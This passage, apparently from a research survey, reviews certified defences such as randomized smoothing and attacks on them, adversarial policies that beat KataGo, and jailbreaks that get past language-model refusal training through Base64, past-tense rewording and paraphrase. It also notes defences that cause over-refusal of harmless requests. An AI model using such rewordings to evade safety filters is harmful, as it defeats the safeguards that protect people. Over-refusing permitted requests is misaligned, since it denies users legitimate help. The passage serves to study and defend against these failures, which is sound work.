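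$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into z. The formula follows from considering the worst possible base classifier:

1. An attacker moves the input by δ, a change of length ‖δ‖. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. Points further along the direction of δ become more likely, and points further back become less likely. The size of this effect depends only on a point's position along that direction.
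3. The move therefore does the most harm to A if A holds exactly the points furthest back. The boundary of A is then a flat surface at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original input.
4. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖. A keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the copies.
5. By the same argument, B receives at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
6. A still wins if Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is less than R.

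If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A total change of this size is enough for an attacker to turn one colour value from black to white. If the attacker spreads it evenly over all 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image, each changes by 0.003, about three quarters of one grey level. The noise is much larger, with a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels per value.

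An ordinary network cannot recognize much under so much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Their ImageNet results show what this cost:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The ordinary network of the same design that Itazuri and colleagues tested had 75.84% clean accuracy.

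Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the team estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius at this confidence level cannot exceed about 3.8σ. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images.

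### What the proof covers

All these methods prove that the answer is constant near a particular input, but not that it is right. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers because test images come with labels, but a deployed system has no labels to check against. The proof also does not cover changes outside the ball, such as a rotation or fog. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a 224×224 image covers an ℓ∞ change of only a third of a grey level. If a change within the ball alters what the picture shows, the constant answer is then wrong, as with the certified MNIST network that disagreed with people.

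A deployed system also has to certify the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. A certificate with radius r guarantees that the original image would have received the same answer, provided the attacker moved it by less than r. An attacker who moves it further can push it deep into the region of a wrong class, where the wrong answer may receive a large certificate.

### Wrong answers with large certificates

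*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents an attack that makes a classifier issue a large certificate for a wrong label. The changes to the image are much larger than the certified radius but hard to notice, because they vary smoothly across the picture and alter red, green and blue by similar amounts, much like soft shading. The attack adjusts this shading until a large batch of noisy copies of the image gets the same wrong label. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate.

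The most flexible version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier gave an answer. These are the average certified radii:

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

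On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certificates than the answers for natural images. On ImageNet, this was barely true at the lowest noise level and false at the others, though the team tried only ten wrong classes there to save computing time.

Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that every one of these certificates was true, because the classifier gave the same label to every image within the stated radius. But a large radius is not evidence that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the image.

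### Shrinking classes and the limits of dimension

Smoothing also changes the classifier. Each answer depends on a wide neighbourhood, so a class surrounded by other classes loses votes as the noise grows. Suppose a class fills a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves nearly every copy of an input by about 28, so the class gets almost no votes even when the input is at the centre of the ball.

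Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 networks trained and smoothed with the same noise:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean radius, correct answers | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
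| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The last column counts a wrong answer as a radius of zero. A developer who reported only the radius for correct answers would see steady improvement even as the classifier lost the ability to recognize whole classes. At σ = 1, one network recognized 68% of ships and 22% of cats. Cats were also among the classes that PGD training hurt.

Training on noisy images reduces the problem. Without it, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5. But Mohapatra and colleagues proved, for simple artificial datasets, that a large gap between classes can remain even with such training.

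High resolution can also reduce the radius that smoothing can certify. Several teams proved that, for common kinds of noise, the largest certifiable radius under an ℓp limit shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of input values. The radius does not shrink under ℓ2, where the exponent is zero, but under ℓ∞ it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 image, so its ℓ∞ limit is a seventh as large. Stronger noise would compensate, but it eventually hides the image's content, although Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before this happens.

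*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that these limits come from how researchers compute certificates, and that smoothing itself can do better. Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from p_A and p_B alone. The worst case in that proof has a flat boundary, but a real boundary may be curved in a way that makes the classifier more robust. A developer can learn about the curvature by testing the base classifier with other kinds of noise, without changing the smoothed classifier or its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a check with two sizes of noise suggested that nearly half the correctly classified images could get a better certificate.

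In theory, using enough kinds of noise brings the certificate as close as desired to the best possible one. But the number of kinds needed in the general proof grows exponentially with the input's dimension, so for large images this is practical only if the developer already knows something about the shape of the decision boundary.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that rounding can make a smoothing certificate false. They built a base classifier that takes a noisy value x and checks whether computing (x − a) + a, with a = 210/255, gives exactly x. The check nearly always succeeds if x came from adding noise to a, but only about 46% of the time if x came from adding noise to 0.

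The smoothed classifier therefore gives one answer at 210/255 and another at 0, which is about 0.82 away. The usual procedure still certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the two inputs, but rounding leaves traces that show which input a copy came from.

Voráček and Hein applied the same trick to images, building a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. It had 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test images at a radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a regulator's test.

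Voráček and Hein also provided a repair, a version of smoothing that gives valid certificates under rounding. It needs only a source of fair coin flips and takes almost no extra time for images, whose values come in fixed steps. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very close to the old ones. The known false certificates thus come from classifiers built to produce them, but the repair adds so little time that Voráček and Hein recommend it for all such images. In Lipschitz networks, rounding errors stay small because no layer magnifies them much.

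### Certificates that help an attacker

A certificate marks out an area in which an attacker need not search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this to find smaller adversarial changes:

1. Compute the certificate at the current image and take a step that ends just outside its radius.
2. Repeat from the new image until the classifier's answer changes.
3. Compute the certificate of the wrong answer. Any move within that radius keeps the answer wrong, so move back towards the original image by almost that distance.
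4. Repeat the third step to make the change as small as possible.

The attack produced the smallest changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues recommend that developers keep certificates and class probabilities secret. Secrecy offers less protection against someone who has a copy of the network and can compute the certificates. Even then, the attack cannot succeed inside a valid certified radius. The attack can also help the defender, because the distance to the nearest known attack shows how much room there is to improve the certificate.

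### Accuracy and cost in 2026

Smoothing still certifies more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do, but it takes far more computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a substitute that takes less, called the proxy certificate. The developer runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and uses the results to choose a confidence threshold. The deployed system then approves an image if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy is above the threshold.

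These are the results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, including LipNeXt, which has a different design:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Passes through the network per image | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 56.1% | 2,000 | Each image, with high confidence |
| Proxy certificate | 48.5% | 51 | The average over future images |
| LipNeXt | 41.2% | 1 | Each image |

The proxy method uses fifty of its passes to choose the label. It guarantees that, on average, the system will approve no more than 5% of images whose answer was changed by an attack within the radius. In the test, the rate was 2.3%. The rate can be higher for a particular class. The guarantee also assumes that the original images resemble those used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which originals to submit.

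The proxy also falls behind smoothing quickly as the radius grows, certifying 28.0% of images at 0.5 compared with 47.6% for smoothing. A developer can instead use the proxy as a first check and run the full certificate only on images it rejects. At the smaller radius, this took an average of 829 passes and approved slightly more images than smoothing alone, partly because some approvals were mistaken.

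Larger models can greatly increase the share of images certified. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images in 2019. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) reached about 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before a large vision transformer classified it. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 51.6% using a similar combination with 10,000 passes per image.

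### Certificates for language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that normally distributed noise makes no sense for such inputs, because no token lies a small distance away from another. Certificates for text therefore usually measure an attack by how many characters or tokens it adds, deletes or replaces.

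Erase-and-check, the method of *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, relies on a filter that judges whether a text is harmful. Against an attacker who adds up to d tokens at the end of a request, it works as follows:

1. Erase one token from the end of the prompt, then two, and so on up to d.
2. Run the filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

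One of the shortened versions is the attacker's original request. If the filter flags that request when it appears alone, the system is certain to block the attacked prompt too. But the guarantee fails if the filter doesn't recognize the original request, for instance because the attacker has reworded it. A harmless prompt also has d + 1 chances to trigger a false alarm, so the method can lead to over-refusal. The number of versions to check rises steeply if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, exceeding 166,000 for a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions.

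SmoothLLM replaces the exhaustive check with a vote. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some of the characters in each at random, and runs the language model on all of them. It then checks whether the jailbreak worked on each copy and returns one of the answers from the majority. The method relies on the fact that many jailbreaks stop working when a few characters change.

The original certificate assumes that an attack string always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate did not drop to zero. One fitted curve levelled off at about 4%.

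Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow an attack to survive k changes with a small probability ε. In one of their examples, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character attack string, and each copy has 24 random changes. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, their formula gives each copy at least a 93% chance of defeating the attack. A vote among ten copies then defeats it more than 99.9% of the time.

This figure depends on ε, which the developer estimates from existing attacks. A new attack that survives typing errors better would have a higher ε, and the calculated protection would not apply to it. The threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot adapt to the random changes made to a particular prompt. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses such voting defences in general and reports that its own version also works against adaptive attacks.

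Certificates for text classifiers can avoid assuming how fragile attacks are, but they cover very few changes to the text. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied one to a model that sorts news items into four topics. The model's certified accuracy was 84.7% for one edited token, 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five.

A jailbreak that rewords or translates a request can change far more than five tokens. Kumarappan and Mehrotra leave such meaning-preserving changes to future work. They also treat attacks spread over several conversation turns as a separate threat, and cite research in which psychological manipulation across turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points.

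## 2022 to 2025: Go programs that stayed beatable after adversarial training

The rules of the board game Go fix what an attacker can do, whereas nobody can list every way to alter a photograph or reword a request without changing its meaning. The best Go programs also play far better than any person. From 2022, researchers trained opponents to exploit KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and then tested several ways of making it harder to exploit.

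### Why Go is a favourable test

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than elsewhere. KataGo is so strong in ordinary play that a lack of general skill cannot explain its failures. An attacker can only place a stone or pass. One player's win is the other's loss, so resisting attack is part of playing well. Go therefore has no built-in conflict like the one between clean and robust accuracy in the task Tsipras and colleagues studied.

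In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. The stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Even at 64 visits per move, the December 2023 version of KataGo is stronger than any person.

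### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness that a beginner can understand:

1. The attacker has a small group of stones in an area that KataGo is likely to surround.
2. KataGo's stones form a closed ring around that group.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it.
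4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.
5. The attacker captures the whole ring and wins the game.

For most of such a game, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

To find this weakness, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to play against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. The adversary started with random weights, which encouraged it to explore unusual strategies. During its search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team started it against an early version of KataGo. As the adversary improved, they switched to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more deeply.

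The first adversary used a different trick. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and this adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. After the team added a fixed rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. The team then trained a new adversary the same way against the protected version, and it learned the ring attack.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 chip), about 14% of what KataGo's own training had used. It won every game when KataGo played without search, 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Amateurs could beat the adversary, so it was winning by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than through general skill.

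A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

### Adding attack positions to KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, as Go players found other versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits.

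Tseng and colleagues report that further training took this adversary from 0% back to 92% wins, using 8% of the compute spent on the defended network. Its success depends on how deeply KataGo searches. These are the results for successive KataGo networks, each facing an adversary trained to beat it:

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with deeper search |
|---|---|---|
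| June 2022, before the defence | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

The adversaries differed as well as the networks, so the rising figures after May 2023 do not show that KataGo was getting easier to beat. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network did.

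Between the last two networks, KataGo's developer added positions from the latest attacks to its training. The adversary that had won 65% of games then won only 3%. But the team needed just 293 more GPU-days to turn the May 2023 adversary into one that beat the new network. The new adversary drew KataGo into forming a larger, longer ring.

Another adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using a ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones in a position where KataGo must immediately take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had seemed certain to capture survives. An ordinary player would not offer the stones. Adversarial training probably did not create this weakness, since KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions.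 After he added examples to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then tried to exhaust the possible attacks. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stop improving.
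2. Freeze the new network and train the adversary to beat it.

At 256 visits, the defender usually needed little training to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary. The final defender network also beat all the earlier adversaries. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days in total, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train the defenders.

The ninth adversary, which the final network had not trained against, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team also trained a new adversary from an early version of the original one, without access to the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended network.

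This adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It also uses a shape called a bamboo joint, which *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes as common and usually strong, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in its gap, the defender can play the other and stay connected. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring containing these joints, then threatens to split one. KataGo connects the joint, which fills the ring's last empty point, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones.

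The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, even though strength and robustness have no built-in conflict in Go. With both networks at 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games to the one it had started from, though it remained far stronger than any person.

### A network that can compare distant points

KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's network design might make it vulnerable. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so it may learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings of stones. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board within a single layer.

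Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, without robustness training. It won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

The transformer could fail even on an 11×11 board. With 512 visits, it gave white a 79.9% chance of winning from a position that black was winning. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly.

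This result rules out convolution as the only cause of the vulnerability, but it doesn't show that every other design is vulnerable. The transformer had only 16 layers and was trained much less than KataGo. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer, although most of that went into the original attack on KataGo.

### Resistance to shapes without the general concept

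All the successful adversaries from the nine rounds used the same general method of attack, varying only the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People can defend against all these versions in much the same way, but each one could beat a network trained on the others.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program misjudges ring-shaped groups because of how its network learns. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network applies rules of thumb from ordinary groups, which are wrong for some rings. With added examples, it now correctly judges most of the positions it used to misjudge. But rings vary in size, empty points and surrounding groups, and these differences produce too many combinations to cover one by one, whereas a person can often understand the idea from a few examples.

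Adversarial training changed how KataGo processes rings. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals on two boards that differed by one stone, where only one board had a complete ring. The signals were similar in earlier layers but differed sharply in a few channels at layer 26. Training on attack positions had changed the same channels in a similar way. The hardened network had therefore learned something about rings in general, but not enough to handle new versions reliably.

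There is also some evidence that the training protected against attacks it did not include. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network was not used in the nine rounds of training, and it won only 5% of games against the resulting network. Resistance to this adversary improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off.

### Attack cost as a measure of robustness

Since any Go program short of perfect play can lose, Tseng and colleagues did not require their networks to be unbeatable. They used three tests:

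- A network should not lose through a blunder that an ordinary player would avoid.
- Training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of compute.
- Its results against an adversary should improve quickly when it searches more.

All the defended networks failed the first test. The second gives only an upper limit on the compute needed for a successful attack, because someone may find an attack that needs less. For an attacking program that wins half its games, that limit is at most the compute used to train the defended network, since an equally strong copy would also win half.

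The fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train, about 5% of the 28,296 that went into the final network. But 21,681 of those were for KataGo's ordinary training. The adversary took about a fifth as many as the remaining 6,615, which cover the defence and the earlier adversaries it relied on.

The nine rounds did make some attacks require more computing. The fresh adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after only 500 GPU-days of training, but at 4,096 visits it won 4% even after its full training. A second new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Developers could therefore largely stop these two attacks with more search, which takes more computing per move, but more search did not stop the ninth adversary.

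A failed attack can also make a network look more robust than it is. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat, but the ninth later beat all of those networks, even at 4,096 visits. An adversary can stall in training and then suddenly improve, as the original one did, so a plateau is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Defending against a fixed attack takes little effort, so the main obstacle is the effort of finding new ones. They suggest generating attacks faster and training against varied opponents instead of copies of the same program.

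### Newer networks

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They trained this network and a purely convolutional one on a million human games, then had both play the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings. Over 720 games each, the convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games and the mixed one lost 23.91%.

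The mixed design clearly helped against that adversary, but the team did not train a new adversary to beat the mixed design. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had also done well against the original adversary, but not against a version trained further to beat the transformer.

KataGo has continued to improve. The KataGo project announced a larger and very strong network on its training page in April 2026, and AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that a transformer-based version makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither announcement includes a test against a newly trained adversary. Greater strength alone is little reassurance, because Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as its ordinary play improved. In the Go Magic interview, KataGo's creator still describes the underlying problem as unsolved.

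## 2022 to 2026: refusal training that misses simple rewordings

KataGo's developer could add rings of stones to its training, but the rings came in too many forms to list. Harmful requests to a language model come in even more forms, because anyone can reword a request without changing what it asks for. Developers train a model to refuse a limited set of examples and rely on it to refuse rewordings too. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers found that models often failed to refuse reworded requests, sometimes when only the verb tense had changed.

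### A filter for violent stories

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) tried adversarial training on text without limiting how much an attacker could change. They wanted a system that would continue a short story without injuring any characters. One language model wrote the next sentence, and a second model, the classifier, rejected the sentence if it seemed to describe an injury.

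The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier rated as safe.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

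The final classifier took about twice as long to fool. Contractors needed 26 minutes per success with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its weaknesses had probably existed before the adversarial training.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary excerpts. With or without it, the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries and rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages.

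The team later decided that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced an openly violent passage that the final classifier accepted. The classifier had also learned little from the attacks in its training. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted passages, most of which contained injuries. The published results used a much stricter cut-off, which rejected any passage the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury.

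The researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize signs of the contractors' methods. Many contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once while the contractors worked with the tool. More frequent updates might have forced them to find new tactics.

### Abilities that refusal training does not reach

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that similar failures in chatbots result from what they call mismatched generalization. A language model first learns from a huge and varied collection of text, then goes through safety training on a much smaller and narrower set of examples, so it has many abilities that safety training doesn't cover. If a request depends on one of these abilities, the model may be able to answer it but fail to refuse.

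Their clearest example is Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 from web pages, but safety training probably includes few harmful requests written in it. GPT-4 answered some encoded requests that it would have refused in plain English.

The team described a second cause, competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict.

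The researchers used both ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 that they had taken or adapted from the developers' safety tests. These results support the explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers could not inspect the training data.

Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. A larger model learns more abilities in its first stage of training, and safety training may leave more of them uncovered unless it expands too. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

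### Requests in the past tense

Few users write in Base64, but every user writes about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from a standard collection called JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into a question about how people did such things in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if the model gave a harmful answer to any of them. These are the success rates for seven of the ten models they tested:

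| Model | Direct request | Past tense (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (Llama 3 70B as judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

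The 20 attempts explain only part of the effect. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense question succeeded 57% of the time.

The two judges often disagreed, partly because it is hard to say when an answer about the past becomes harmful. The reasoning model o1-preview, for example, often gave general information that would be of limited use to an attacker. The first judge's figures may therefore overstate the practical danger, but even the second judge's figures are far higher than those for direct requests. The attack worked less well on topics such as harassment, where the request usually contains words that reveal its harmful intent.

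OpenAI made GPT-4o more resistant to a known attack than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o was more vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. The known attack adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. With strings that other researchers had optimised on a different model, it succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o.

The last model in the table, R2D2, was adversarially trained against optimised strings. According to the first judge, past-tense requests succeeded more often on R2D2 than on any other model, although R2D2 also answered many of the direct requests.

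Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested two reasons why the future tense worked less well than the past tense. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the past as harmless history.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was easy to train to refuse harmful requests in the past tense. The researchers trained it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 2% of the training data and ordinary conversations the rest, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, though the model then refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. The test requests were also in the past tense, so the result does not show how the model would handle other rewordings.

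### Locating the weakness inside a model

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, investigated the cause of the past-tense weakness in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Past-tense requests succeeded on these models 28% to 51% of the time. In each model, they looked for attention heads, small units that pass information between words, that contributed to successful past-tense jailbreaks but not to failed ones.

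Switching off these heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the jailbreak success rate from 42% to 29%. A simple classifier using the output of one head could tell past-tense requests from present-tense ones with 77% accuracy. Park and colleagues concluded that the model may recognize the harm in a past-tense request but treat the request as a historical question and fail to refuse. The heads can explain only part of this failure, since most successful jailbreaks still worked without them.

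The team then trained the model to refuse past-tense requests while adjusting the output of these heads, and removed the adjustment afterwards. The past-tense success rate fell to 8%. Success rates also fell for two attacks not used in this training, from 15% to 1% for optimised strings and from 30% to 15% for requests rewritten in logical form. But the model also refused far more harmless requests, which may account for some of the protection.

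Park and colleagues also tried the simpler repair of training on past-tense refusals and ordinary conversations, which had worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not work as reliably on other models. On Gemma 2 9B, a mix with 5% refusals stopped every past-tense jailbreak but lowered the model's MMLU score from 72.2% to 43.1%. The same mix barely helped Qwen2.5 7B, where the jailbreak success rate fell from 51% to 47%.

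### Ordinary paraphrases

An attacker may not need special wording. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o paraphrase each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests about 1,000 times, without asking it to make the requests more likely to succeed.

The researchers also had a model without safety training write harmful answers to the original requests, then had GPT-4o write questions that would fit those answers. GPT-4o refused all the original requests but wrote these questions. The researchers concluded that training a model not to answer harmful questions does not necessarily stop it from writing them.

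The table shows the share of requests for which at least one version worked, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Model | Original wording, one attempt | About 1,000 paraphrases | About 1,000 answer-based questions | Average number of successful paraphrases per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 67% | 89% | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 53% | 91% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 68% | 89% | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 92% | 99% | 264 |
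| Mistral 7B | 35% | 91% | 97% | 357 |

The first three models refused about 98% of the paraphrases. Their training had generalized well by that measure, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts could still get a harmful answer to most requests. Addepalli and colleagues suspected that these models had seen the original JailbreakBench requests in training, which would make their perfect scores on the original wording misleading.

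The answer-based questions add detail and can drift from the original request. The attack succeeded less often when the questions were more similar to the original, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo it still succeeded for close to 80% of requests at a similarity of 0.7, where 1 means the same.

Natural wording also got past SmoothLLM most of the time. This defence takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt. It reduced the success rate of a leading search-based attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 93% to 4%, but reduced the rate for the answer-based questions only from 95% to 82%, because an ordinary question keeps its meaning after a few random changes.

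### Rewordings and newer models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI found Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 particularly vulnerable to past-tense requests, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks in these tests, VentureBeat reported.

*ADVERSA* (2026) reports five automated conversations with each of three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker succeeded in 4 of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round. Two of those three attacks presented the request as academic research. *PAST2HARM* (2026) found that past-tense requests still worked on image generators. These results show that rewording or reframing a request remained a problem in 2026, but they do not include a past-tense success rate for the leading chat models of late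 2026.

### Training on changes inside the model

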